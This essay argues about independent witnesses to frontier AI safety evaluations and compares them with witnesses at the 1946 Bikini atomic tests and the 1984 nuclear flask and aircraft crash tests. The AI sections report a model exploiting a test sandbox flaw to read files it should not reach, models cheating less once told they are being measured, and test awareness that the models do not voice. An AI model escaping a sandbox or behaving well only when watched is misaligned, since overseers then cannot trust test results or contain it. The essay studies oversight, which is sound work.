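# Independent witnesses and public communication in frontier AI safety testing

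## What a witness to an AI safety test could see

An AI safety test, which specialists call an evaluation, is meant to find out whether an AI model can or will do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, breaking into a company's network, or secretly sabotaging its users' work. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests before they release a major model. They run most of them in private with their own staff and invite a few outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, to run others. The public learns the results mainly from the system card, the report a company publishes with a new model.

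In other fields, reporters, foreign observers and lay committee members have sometimes watched dangerous or disputed tests in which they had no part. A witness to an AI safety test would watch how the testers work and report on it, without running the test or judging the model. Whether AI safety tests should have witnesses depends first on what a witness could see.

### One test from start to finish

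A good example is the automated behavioural audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September 2026. Staff wanted to know how the model behaves in awkward situations and whether it behaves worse than earlier models. They turned this broad question into about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, covering attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave, and routine work.

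Other tests are narrower. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research concerned the model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. A layperson can follow this step well and might ask useful questions about it, for instance about why most of Anthropic's sessions are in English, which the company itself lists as a gap.

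Next the testers choose a version of the model. A company saves "snapshots" during training and also keeps a "helpful-only" variant without the safeguards that make the released model refuse some requests. Several of Anthropic's published biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. A witness in the room sees only a version's name on a screen. Only someone with access to the company's systems can confirm that the name belongs to the model customers later get.

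The test also needs an environment, which a second AI model, the investigator, simulates. It writes the target model's instructions, plays the user, and can invent the results when the target opens a file or runs a program. In Anthropic's main runs, the target can also use real tools on isolated computers, or sandboxes. The investigator can rewind a conversation and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. A layperson would spot crude fakery, but it takes a specialist to spot subtler fakery. For example, Souly and colleagues had to study the requests that a real coding product sends before they could imitate it convincingly.

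Once the runs begin, a witness has very little to watch. Anthropic's audit comprises about 4,100 sessions for each model. A witness could read a handful in a day, and the events that matter may be too rare to appear in so few. When an outside partner of Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in the partner's sandbox in one of thousands of trials and read files it should not have reached. The partner then searched its records and found that the earlier Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. A witness present on either occasion would almost certainly have been looking at a different trial.

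Witnesses often can't solve this problem by reading the transcript, the full written record of what a model was told, wrote and did, because it is too long. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a single run in which an AI agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent delegated work to assistants 79 times, and the run generated 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the usual rate of three words to four tokens, that is nearly ten million words, or about four months of full-time reading.

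So a third model, the judge, reads the transcripts. In Anthropic's audit, the judge was Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model that also served as one of the investigators. It scored each transcript on several dozen traits, such as deceiving users or helping with weapons. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models and are hard to interpret on their own.

In the sabotage test, the automatic grader flagged a small share of transcripts. Souly and colleagues read a subset of those and found that every one was a false alarm. Typically, the model had given reasonable grounds for a less than ideal choice. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute's staff calibrate automatic graders against scores given by human experts. Having several graders vote does not replace that check, because graders can agree and still be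 wrong, as Pilditch and colleagues point out. A lay witness could sit with the human reviewers and record how many transcripts they opened and whether they disagreed. Deciding who was right takes expertise, and reading only the flagged transcripts cannot reveal misconduct that the grader missed.

People judge how dangerous a model is, and they weigh other evidence besides the scores. When Anthropic had experts try to plan chemical attacks with the model's help, two chemistry experts rated that help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and a third gave it zero. The company also estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour as "low", up from "very low", and cited recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests as the reason. A witness who had watched every minute of the behavioural audit would still have needed to attend the meeting where the estimate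 was discussed to learn that reason. A layperson can follow much of a meeting, including who objected and what answer they got.

Last, the company chooses what to include in the system card. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a draft of the section on the model's conduct, along with many internal discussions, and asked it to look for misrepresentations. The review called the draft accurate but listed omissions, including two observations that staff had grouped internally with the sandbox incident and that the card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' approval to describe them and thought both were less concerning than the incident it did report. A witness who had seen the internal list of incidents could have noticed the same gap without any technical training and, unlike the model, would have been independent of Anthropic.

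### When the model recognises the test

Another difficulty is that an AI model, unlike a car in a crash test or a sample in a chemical assay, can often detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it is being tested, the result can't be used to predict how it will behave elsewhere.

The transcript sometimes shows that the target suspects a test. In the sabotage test, Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the testers could not read GPT-5's reasoning. The investigator may also rewind the conversation when the target voices suspicion, so a witness who saw only the final versions would tend to underestimate how often this happened.

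More recent models may recognise a test without saying so. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant awareness of being tested that the model did not always put into words. Anthropic now also looks for this awareness with tools that interpret the model's internal activity. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators tied such awareness to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that this figure does not show how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

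An informal experiment suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can change that behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line stated that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment was a couple of days' work and covered only one situation, and peralice calls it very tentative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

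The model receives no information about a witness standing behind the tester unless someone mentions the witness in the prompt. However, anything unusual in the set-up of a run staged for visitors could reveal to the model that it is being tested, so it is better for witnesses to watch ordinary runs.

### Four roles

People who call for "independent eyes" on AI testing often have different jobs in mind.

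| Role | What the person does | What the person can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Watches and reports, without running the test or judging the model | What the testers did in the witness's presence, and what they declined to show |
| Evaluator | Runs tests or examines evidence and reaches a finding | The finding, within the limits of the access the company gave |
| Auditor | Checks a company's claims and procedures against its records or an agreed standard | Whether the company did what it claims to have done |
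| Participant | Takes part in a test, for instance by trying to get dangerous help from the model | What happened in their own sessions |

Deeper access to a model makes an evaluator's findings more credible. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish "black-box" access, where evaluators can only question a model and read its output, from "white-box" access to its internal workings. They also count time as part of access. For example, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

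Auditors have a different problem. No standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

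Participants know their own part of a test very well. In a test for Anthropic, five biologists paired with AI specialists spent 16 hours planning a defence against an engineered crop disease, and seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task impossible without the model. These ratings are good evidence about the participants' own experience but much weaker evidence about what a hostile team could do.

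One person can hold more than one role. Embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside the company, see much of what a witness would see. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports doubts about how much access one such programme gives.

### Trust and accountability

Trust in a safety test is a belief that somebody carried it out properly, and that belief may be false. Advocates of outside scrutiny often promise that it will build trust, and Charnock and colleagues name greater confidence among governments, regulators and the public as one of the two main benefits of wider access.

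In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which the recipient may lack. More trust is therefore a poor aim by itself, because people can trust someone who is untrustworthy, as the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff did. O'Neill recommends trusting the trustworthy and distrusting the rest, which requires evidence of an institution's competence, honesty and reliability.

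Accountability is the ability of outsiders to find out what a company did and to impose consequences for it. Trust and accountability can move in opposite directions. If a witness reported that nobody read the flagged transcripts, trust in the company would deservedly fall, but a regulator would have something to act on. A friendly visitor's description of a busy laboratory and conscientious staff may raise trust without making the company any more accountable.

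### Boyle's air pump

The idea of settling doubts about an experiment by having people watch it goes back at least to the seventeenth century. Around 1659, Robert Boyle and his assistant Robert Hooke began experiments with a pump that drew the air out of a glass globe. Few people could afford such a machine or make it work, so most had to take someone's word for the results. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe how Boyle responded to this problem. He performed experiments before people of standing and named some of them in print, including the mathematicians John Wallis and Seth Ward and the young Christopher Wren. He also wrote long, detailed reports, with engravings and accounts of failed trials, so that distant readers could picture the experiments almost as if they were present. Shapin and Schaffer call this "virtual witnessing".

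The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected, among other things, that the meetings were not truly public, because the experimenters controlled who came in.

A system card resembles Boyle's written report more closely than an AI transcript does. An interested party writes it for readers, chooses the details and, in the best cases, includes the failures. A transcript also lets people examine a test they did not attend, but it is closer to what witnesses in the room saw. When a test consists of text going into a model and coming out, a person with the complete transcript sees nearly the same thing as a person at the screen, and neither can see awareness that the model does not put into words.

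A transcript alone doesn't show whether it is complete, which version of the model produced it, or how many other runs the company didn't release. A witness who is present during testing could help establish these facts, provided they stay longer than an afternoon and see the log of all the runs.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep outsiders away. Some tests produce dangerous knowledge. In one test that Anthropic uses, a model must design DNA fragments that can be assembled into a virus and that get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. A successful transcript would be partly a recipe. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can inspect a model's safety filters learn how to get round them. They also warn that trade secrets can leak in unexpected ways. For instance, a skilled outsider can work out details of a model's design from the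 probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

Test questions also lose their value once they are known, because developers can train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, so evaluators keep secrets from the companies too. UK AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it divides its own staff into groups that see only what they need.

These reasons are stronger against publishing transcripts than against admitting a witness. None of them is clearly a reason to stop a witness from reporting how many runs took place, how many transcripts a human read, or whether anyone dissented from the conclusion. An information barrier, a device or procedure that shows an inspector only the answer to an agreed question, may help where that answer is harder to separate from the secret. But a company that decides alone what counts as sensitive can also hide what is merely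 embarrassing. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report in redacted form. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions in this field will be a political and commercial matter rather than a technical one.

Hobbes's complaint raises the first question to ask about any group of observers, which is who chose them. The second is whether they saw the event itself, a selection from it, or a performance. The third is what they could publish and whether the host could remove anything. The last and hardest is what changed because of what they reported. Evidence that public belief shifted is not evidence that anyone changed a procedure, delayed a decision or lost a job.

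## Reporters and foreign observers at the Bikini bomb tests, 1946

In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of empty ships at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. These were the first nuclear explosions since Nagasaki. The Navy wanted to learn what the bomb did to ships and to show that fleets still had a future, which some Army air commanders doubted. Vice Admiral William Blandy led the joint Army-Navy task force of about 42,000 people that ran the tests, named Operation Crossroads. The government announced the tests months ahead and invited reporters, members of Congress and foreign observers to watch. Wellerstein (2016), in *Operation Crossroads at 70*, thinks probably no nuclear power has ever held a more public test series.

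### Who came and what they were told

The United States invited foreign observers on diplomatic grounds. In January 1946, according to a newspaper report headed *May Be Invited*, President Truman approved a proposal to invite members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, the body set up to discuss international control of atomic weapons. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that eleven countries sent two observers each. The two Soviet observers were not disinterested. Simon Alexandrov was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project, and the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov wrote a long report for the project's chief, Lavrenty Beria. The Americans also watched the observers. An officer with an intelligence background sailed on their ship, the Panamint, with the task of "looking after" them.

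The Navy had moved the 167 people of Bikini to another atoll in March. Only their leader, Juda, saw an explosion. Someone flew him in the day before the second test, without waiting for approval from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. *Bikini Overture*, a chapter of the official report, mentions "much embarrassment" at his arrival.

Counts of the reporters differ. Mitchel (1946), in *Operation Crossroads*, gives more than 160, including 118 on the press ship Appalachian. The Naval History and Heritage Command puts 131 on that ship, from seven countries including the Soviet Union. About 30 others stayed at the Kwajalein air base, 240 miles away. Only one reporter, Bill Downs of CBS radio, flew in the observation plane behind the bomber. According to *1946. Bill Downs Covers the Bikini Atoll Nuclear Tests* (2013), the three big American news agencies protested because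 his report would be the first bulletin to reach the press and they wanted a neutral party to send it.

The official aim of admitting the press was "to satisfy the public as to the fairness and general results". Critics in Washington suspected that the Navy would rig the tests in its own favour, but Mitchel, who served on the task force's press staff, argued that the joint command and the lack of censorship ruled this out. Reporters toured the target fleet on the day before the first explosion and could write about whatever they saw. But the task force kept the bomb's design and most of the measurements secret. At one press conference the technical director introduced an expert from Los Alamos, the laboratory that made the bombs, as a man who would tell reporters almost anything "except what you want to know". The task force also reviewed all photographs before release.

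### Able

On 1 July a B-29 dropped the first bomb, Able, over a target array centred on the battleship Nevada. The bomb missed the Nevada by 2,130 feet, according to Delgado's *The Archeology of the Atomic Bomb*, and burst almost directly above a transport that carried important instruments. Five ships sank. The press ship was at least 18 miles away. An Army colonel watching from about 20 miles reported that the heat, blast and sound were only faintly perceptible.

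Reporters had to file within hours, and the obvious measure of the bomb was the number of ships it had sunk, so many reported that it was a disappointment. Mitchel calls these the "not-so-much" stories, after a remark attributed to a Russian observer. He adds that two radio reporters at Kwajalein made the coverage worse by falsely reporting that the bomb had exploded a mile and a half too high. The next day the reporters toured the fleet again and saw the wrecked decks and superstructures near the centre, but many stuck to their first account.

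The press officer had an obvious motive to blame the press, but confidential reports by Army observers support his account of the damage. Colonel Herbert Gee wrote that the fleet had suffered "a staggering blow", and that his group was amused by the efforts of naval officers, including Blandy, to discount it. The reporters' disappointed stories therefore suited the Navy. In a top secret report a few weeks later, the Joint Chiefs' evaluation board concluded that radiation from the flash would have killed everyone on ships within a mile.

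Before the tests, the Federation of American Scientists warned that the number of ships destroyed would be a poor standard. Newsweek's *Breath-Holding Before a Blast* told readers that the visible damage was unlikely to be very spectacular. Some reporters did find the real story. A Pittsburgh Press article of 5 July, reproduced in an online thread called *Operation Crossroads*, reported that crews would have died. Three days later the same paper ran a story, also in the thread, in which the submarine Skate "thumbed its nose" at the bomb by sailing under its own power.

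No spectator could tell why the bomb had missed, and officially the cause was unknown. Wellerstein draws on the standard history, *Operation Crossroads* (1994), by Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini. The most likely explanation comes from Paul Tibbets, who commanded the atomic bombing unit and blamed the crew's faulty weather data. When Tibbets repeated the drop with dummy bombs, the bomb landed close to the target with the correct data but missed by nearly as much as Able had with the faulty data.

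### Baker

On 25 July the task force set off the second bomb, Baker, 90 feet under water. By Delgado's count, only 75 of 114 press representatives had stayed for it. They watched a column of water rise more than a mile and fall back over the fleet. Mitchel considers their descriptions accurate on the whole, but they could not see that the water was intensely radioactive.

The radiation monitors could measure the radiation. On the destroyer Hughes, the safe time on the foredeck was about eight minutes. Fireboats hosed the ship down, which roughly halved the radiation and left 9.6 roentgens a day at the bow and 36 at the stern. More hosing made no measurable difference. The official limit for a person was 0.1 roentgens a day.

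David Bradley, a doctor who worked as a radiation monitor, describes in *No Place to Hide* (1948) how a crew scrubbed part of the battleship New York with lye until the deck looked clean enough to eat from. His Geiger counter still registered radiation, which bewildered the chief in charge. According to the National Security Archive, Blandy and his officers were also slow to grasp that a spotless deck could be dangerous. The monitors had no field instrument that could detect the alpha particles plutonium gives off, so they discovered how far the plutonium had spread only after samples from inside the cruiser Prinz Eugen tested positive. On 10 August, after repeated warnings from his radiation safety adviser, Stafford Warren, Blandy halted the clean-up at Bikini.

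Very little of this appeared in newspapers at the time. The crisis peaked in August, but Mitchel's count of press reports from Bikini stops at 31 July. An Army observer marked his memo on the contamination "secret", explaining that the Navy considered it the toughest part of the test. In early September Blandy announced that all but nine of 92 ships had been affected, but his total combined radioactive ships with those sunk or damaged by the blasts. Mitchel's article, published in October, lists the ships that each bomb sank and includes one sentence saying that the list leaves out radioactivity.

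A reporter could have gotten this story without knowing any nuclear physics, by standing beside the person measuring radiation and asking how long the crew could stay on deck. When a danger is invisible, a witness learns most by watching the people who read the instruments and staying until they finish. The same is true when an AI model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so.

Bradley published because he thought the public needed to know. In 1947 he wrote to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb, that Americans "cannot afford the luxury of ignorance" (quoted in Rauner Library, 2012). His book spent ten weeks on the New York Times best-seller list. In a review titled *No Place to Hide*, Klein, a Caltech engineer who had also been at Bikini, called Bradley a typical member of the radiation safety section. The most effective witness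 to Baker was a member of the task force with a Geiger counter, and his account reached the public two years after the test.

### Laurence and the Nevada press site

William Laurence of the New York Times had much closer access to the bomb project than any reporter had at Bikini. The War Department recruited him in the spring of 1945 to write about the project. He drafted official statements for several possible outcomes of the first nuclear test, Trinity, including one in which the explosion killed people at the site. He was the only journalist at the test, in New Mexico that July, and he later wrote much of the material that the government released after Hiroshima. His role went beyond that of a reporter embedded with troops, who depends on them for access and safety but does not write their announcements.

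In September 1945 the Army took Laurence and other reporters to the Trinity site to rebut Japanese accounts of radiation sickness. People in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were dying of radiation, but his article in the Times treated those accounts as propaganda. Laurence also covered both Bikini tests and, as Delgado points out, he too missed the lasting effect of the radiation. His special access had given him more technical knowledge than his competitors had, but it had also made him part of the organisation he was describing.

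From 1951 the United States also tested bombs in Nevada. Reporters regularly watched from News Nob, a rocky rise roughly ten miles from the explosions. On 22 April 1952 they saw a bomb explode high above the desert while television carried a test live across the country for the first time. Visitors became common enough that the Atomic Energy Commission produced a booklet for them, *Continental Atomic Tests* (1957).

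Observers at News Nob could see the flash and the cloud, but not where the radioactive dust came down. The 1952 explosion was high enough to leave little fallout nearby. A bomb exploded on a tower in May 1953 produced much more, which drifted over St George, Utah. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute reported that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests had reached people throughout the country, largely through milk. Estimates of the thyroid cancers it would eventually cause ranged from about 11,000 to 212,000. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission had warned makers of photographic film in advance about fallout, because it fogged their products, but had not warned milk drinkers.

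Fallout became a worldwide issue in 1954 because of uninvited witnesses, the crew of a Japanese fishing boat called the Lucky Dragon. Radioactive ash from a much larger bomb at Bikini fell on them, and one of them died. Two years later the authorities again let reporters watch a large Pacific test, but only 15 of them, according to the Joint Office of Test Information's *Pooled Group of U. S. Newsmen Invited to Cover Pacific Test* (1956). The commission's chairman later proposed a plan better suited to an invisible danger, in which scientists from 14 nations would watch both an explosion and the analysis of its debris, according to the same office's *Arrangements for Scientists from UN Nations to Observe Reduction of Fallout*.

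### Publicity or a record

There is good evidence that the Bikini invitations were meant as publicity. According to the National Security Archive, the Truman administration invited journalists and foreign observers to support its message that the tests were defensive. Blandy told his staff how to describe the tests' purpose. The Baker broadcast followed a script, and the radio reporters had rehearsed their cues for three days. Crossroads was both an experiment and a demonstration of American power. Alexandrov saw it as a demonstration, and told an American scientist that its purpose was "to frighten the Soviets".

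The publicity from the tests had surprisingly little effect on American opinion. Laurence thought that awe of the bomb had given way to unjustified relief, and Mitchel also believed that the reports had misled the public. But Eberhart (1947) reported on surveys from June and August 1946, before and after the tests, and found that Americans still regarded the bomb as a weapon in a class of its own. Many were surprised that it had not sunk more ships, yet only about one percent said that people had exaggerated the danger. Half were not worried at all, mostly because they felt they could do nothing about the bomb or preferred to leave it to the government.

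These surveys are better evidence than a reporter's impressions, though they cannot separate the effect of the tests from that of other news that summer. The official aim also raises the question of whether people thought the Navy had run the tests fairly. Eberhart gives no figures on this, so the surveys don't show whether the presence of the press reassured people.

The other reading, which is partly true, is that the invitations created a record that people could later use to hold officials to account. The target fleet was public knowledge, so in 1949 the columnist Drew Pearson could report that more than 61 of 73 ships were sunk or destroyed and call the result a "major naval disaster". The Soviet government also used what its observers had seen. After the first Soviet test, in August 1949, Beria reportedly telephoned one of them, Meshcheryakov, to ask whether it had looked like the American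 one.

Reporters wrote little about the radiation doses people had received, and the evidence was in internal memos and measurements. Papers of the Joint Chiefs of Staff show that the evaluation board prepared a cut version of its final report for the public. Senior officials in the State and Defense Departments objected to its release, and the report stayed secret until 1975. The task force had made no serious attempt to identify the people who had inhaled or swallowed dangerous amounts of radioactive material. Some veterans of the tests later developed cancer and sought compensation, but few succeeded until 1988, when Congress stopped requiring them to prove their exposure.

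## The public crash test of a nuclear fuel container, 1984

On 17 July 1984, the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that ran the power stations of England and Wales, crashed a train at about 100 miles an hour into a flask, a steel container for carrying spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived the test, which took place in front of guests at Old Dalby in Leicestershire. Unlike the reporters at Bikini, who missed a danger they could not see, the guests had an excellent view of a simple event with a clear result, but few of them could tell how significant the result was.

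### Why the Board crashed a train

The Board moved about 500 flasks a year to the reprocessing plant at Sellafield. International rules required a flask to withstand, among other things, a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface followed by half an hour in a fire at 800°C. The rules let the owner prove this with scale models and calculations, and the Board did so. Critics wanted to know whether a real flask would behave like a model. According to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, the Board had resisted full-size tests because of their cost.

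The Central Electricity Generating Board responded to the pressure with a four-year test programme costing £4 million. In March 1984 its engineers dropped a full-size fuel flask in public at Cheddar, in Somerset. Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, shows that when MPs asked in April about a low-speed accident at a level crossing, a minister cited a recent drop test to reassure them.

The train crash came next. The Central Electricity Generating Board explained the purpose of the crash in its guest brochure, which is part of *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984). MPs, trade unionists and local councillors had worried that the public did not understand the Board's case. The crash was meant as a dramatic demonstration of the Board's "total confidence" in its flasks. It would yield data, but it was "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise".

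Guests came from London on two chartered trains and watched from stands about 100 metres away, with television monitors and a running commentary. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, count more than 300 reporters and photographers and seven television crews.

The 48-tonne flask lay across the track on its wagon, with an edge of the lid facing the train. It held water, and steel bars in place of fuel. Engineers had raised the pressure inside to 100 pounds per square inch, whereas the pressure in a flask at the end of a typical journey was less than three. A driverless 140-tonne diesel locomotive pulled three empty coaches along eight miles of track and hit the flask. The wrecked locomotive stopped 100 metres further on, and the flask landed 55 metres from the point of impact.

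The pressure in the flask fell from 0.69 to 0.688 megapascals, a loss of 0.29 pounds per square inch out of 100, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). Tso and colleagues point out that the gauge could barely register such a small change. If the loss was real, about half a litre of water had escaped, too little to matter even if the flask had held real fuel.

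Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, then spoke to the cameras. He said that people had refused to take the experts' word and had asked to see it done, and now the Board had done it. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote him as saying that anyone who still doubted was "not going to be convinced by anything". The following year the Board's engineers and their contractor were more careful. They said they believed that the whole programme of tests and calculations had validated the Board's methods and shown that the international rules were strict enough.

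### The flask, the impact and the missing fire

Greenpeace and other critics questioned the choice of flask, the severity of the impact and the absence of a fire. Readers can check much of this criticism against the Board's own papers.

The flask was a new design that the Board was introducing to replace its original flasks. Its body was forged from a single piece of steel, which the brochure advertised as doing away with welds. The engineers chose a new flask for the Cheddar drop because a used one would have needed workshops licensed for radioactive work, and The Railway Magazine reports that the same flask went on to Old Dalby. The choice was sensible, but it meant the crash could not show how an older flask would have fared.

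The objections to the impact were more technical. The Board had taken the wheel assemblies off the wagon, and the rails stopped at the point of impact. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, report other experts' objections that wheels might have dug into the ground and made the blow harder, and that rails might have pierced the flask. The Board disclosed both facts in its technical data pack for the event. It listed the missing wheel assemblies among the changes to the wagon and predicted that the locomotive would run off the end of the track about three tenths of a second after the collision. A guest could have read both statements without suspecting that they mattered.

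According to the pack, the Board's engineers had calculated that the train would hit the flask with about half the peak force of the nine-metre drop, which would have surprised most of the audience. The measured force was lower still, at 29 meganewtons against 75 for the drop, or about 40%. A flask dropped from nine metres lands at only 30 miles an hour, but it hits a surface that does not give way. The locomotive crumpled, which made the crash impressive to watch but limited the force on the flask. The three coaches added nothing to the force, according to the same calculations, because the flask was already moving with the locomotive by the time they pushed.

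This supports the Board's view that its flasks were strong, since one had already passed a harder test. It also means the crash added little to the evidence. A study from the same programme, summarised by Tso and colleagues, found worse obstacles than a locomotive along the routes. The researchers listed rock faces, tunnel mouths and 937 bridges that the trains crossed. They visited 77 of the bridges and found that 55 were higher than the nine-metre drop test. They considered a long fall onto rock extremely unlikely, at about one chance in 100 million per year.

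The Board did not set fire to the flask at Old Dalby. Instead, it calculated how heat would affect a flask already damaged by impact, and backed the calculation with laboratory tests on heated seals. That may have been adequate, but the television audience did not learn what happens when a collision starts a fuel fire.

The brochure also gave a figure that an engineer among the guests would have questioned. The Board put the probability of "a serious accident to a flask" at one in ten million years, while the route study estimated that a collision as severe as the staged one would happen about once in 75,000 years. The brochure does not define "serious", so the two figures may describe different events.

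### Experiments and demonstrations

The sociologist Harry Collins analysed the crash in "Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity" (Social Studies of Science, 1988). He starts from the difference between an experiment and a demonstration.

The outcome of an experiment is not known in advance, and its meaning is open to dispute. If the result is unwelcome, the idea may be wrong or the experimenters may have done the work badly. To tell which, specialists need to know whether the experiment was done competently, and they often disagree about that. Collins calls this the "experimenter's regress". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he explains that such an argument can go on forever because so much experimental skill is never written down.

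A demonstration shows a result that is no longer in dispute. The performers know what will happen and have practised until it happens reliably. Michael Faraday worked on his effects in the basement of the Royal Institution in London before he showed them in the lecture theatre upstairs, and nobody thought the audience was deciding a question in physics.

By this standard the train crash was a demonstration. The flask had stayed intact in every trial with scale models, and the guests' brochure said the real one would "emerge unscathed". There was nothing dishonest about that, but Marshall then treated the result as if it had settled the open question of whether transporting spent fuel was safe, when the crash had shown only that one new flask could survive one kind of collision.

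Collins argues that audiences miss the difference because "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the further people are from the work, the more decisive it looks. Collins and Evans give two reasons. Specialists constantly hear their colleagues' objections, while everyone else gets a condensed account that omits them. Outsiders also usually need a yes or a no, such as whether to let the trains run, and have no use for small uncertainties. A film of a collision is a very condensed account, which leaves out the other flasks, speeds and angles that the engineers might have chosen.

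Engineers who did not work for the Board could have pointed out those choices. Collins and Evans conclude that this crash and an aircraft crash later that year needed fewer judges, all of them experts, including some who represented environmental and safety groups. They note the irony that environmental campaigners, who usually want more public participation, would have benefited from less.

They also remark in passing that viewers seem to have found Marshall unconvincing anyway, but they give no survey figures, so it is hard to know how many did. If they are right, laypeople can discount a conclusion that suits the speaker without knowing anything about wagon wheels. But that kind of suspicion doesn't distinguish a sound test from a flawed one, because viewers would have been just as suspicious if the test had been flawless.

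### The aircraft crash

On 1 December 1984, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deliberately crashed a Boeing 720 airliner at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A pilot on the ground flew it by remote control, with 75 dummies in the passenger seats. The agencies wanted to see whether anti-misting kerosene would prevent a fireball in a crash that passengers could otherwise survive. When a crash tears open an aircraft's tanks, ordinary fuel sprays out as a fine mist that ignites easily. Anti-misting kerosene contains an additive, which NASA describes as a long-chain polymer that had stopped flames from spreading in simulated impacts.

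The aircraft was supposed to slide into steel structures that would rip open the wings but leave the cabin whole. Instead, the left wing hit the ground first, the aircraft veered, and one of the structures cut into an engine. A huge fireball followed. Television viewers saw the additive fail, and newspapers reported it.

To engineers, the test had departed from its plan. A NASA report, *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration*, calls the result a setback for the fuel researchers but lists conditions that they had never meant to test. The ignition sources were unexpectedly hot, and air flowed over the wings in ways untried with the new fuel. Much of the fuel that escaped was "degraded", meaning that equipment on board had broken up its long molecules. This makes anti-misting kerosene easier for an engine to burn but removes its protection. Collins and Evans add that, according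 to experts, the fire was less severe than it looked, some passengers could have escaped, and unburned fuel had helped to cool the flames at first.

The engineers also learned things unrelated to the fuel. The *Controlled Impact Demonstration Review* (1985) reports that every emergency exit still worked, that all but one row of seats stayed in place, and that fire-blocking layers in the seats gave significant protection.

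Collins and Evans side with the engineers, but I think the spectators had a better case than Collins and Evans allow. The additive was supposed to prevent a fireball in a survivable crash, and there was a fireball even though the 1985 review judged this impact survivable. Real accidents don't follow a plan either, so a fuel that works only when the aircraft hits the ground at the intended angle would be of limited use to an airline. Still, a single crash with a cut-open engine is weak evidence about how the fuel would do in most others. The military news site SOFREP reports that the result ended the FAA's effort to make airlines use the additive, though it is unclear whether the pictures or the data contributed more.

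The two crashes also show how much the scrutiny of a test depends on whether its sponsors like the result. After the aircraft burned, its engineers examined every departure from the plan. The Board had no reason to dwell on the missing wheels once the flask had survived, so outsiders had to bring them up.

### A say in the design

A witness who arrives on the day can confirm the train's speed and read the pressure gauge, but by then the sponsor has chosen the flask and removed the wagon's wheels. To vouch for more than what happens that day, a witness needs a say in the test's design, or an adviser who has one. At Old Dalby, an adviser might have asked for an older flask or a wagon with its wheels on. The Board could have refused, perhaps with good reason, and the witness could then have reported both the request and the answer. Before the aircraft crash, a witness could have asked whether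 the result would still count if the aircraft missed its line, and a written answer at that point would have been more useful than an explanation afterwards.

This kind of influence has drawbacks. Someone can always think of a harder blow, and a sponsor can't test them all. The crash at Old Dalby took a team of 20 people a year and a half to prepare, and they could not repeat it. An adviser who has approved a design may also be reluctant to criticise the result, which is a reason to keep the roles of adviser and witness separate.

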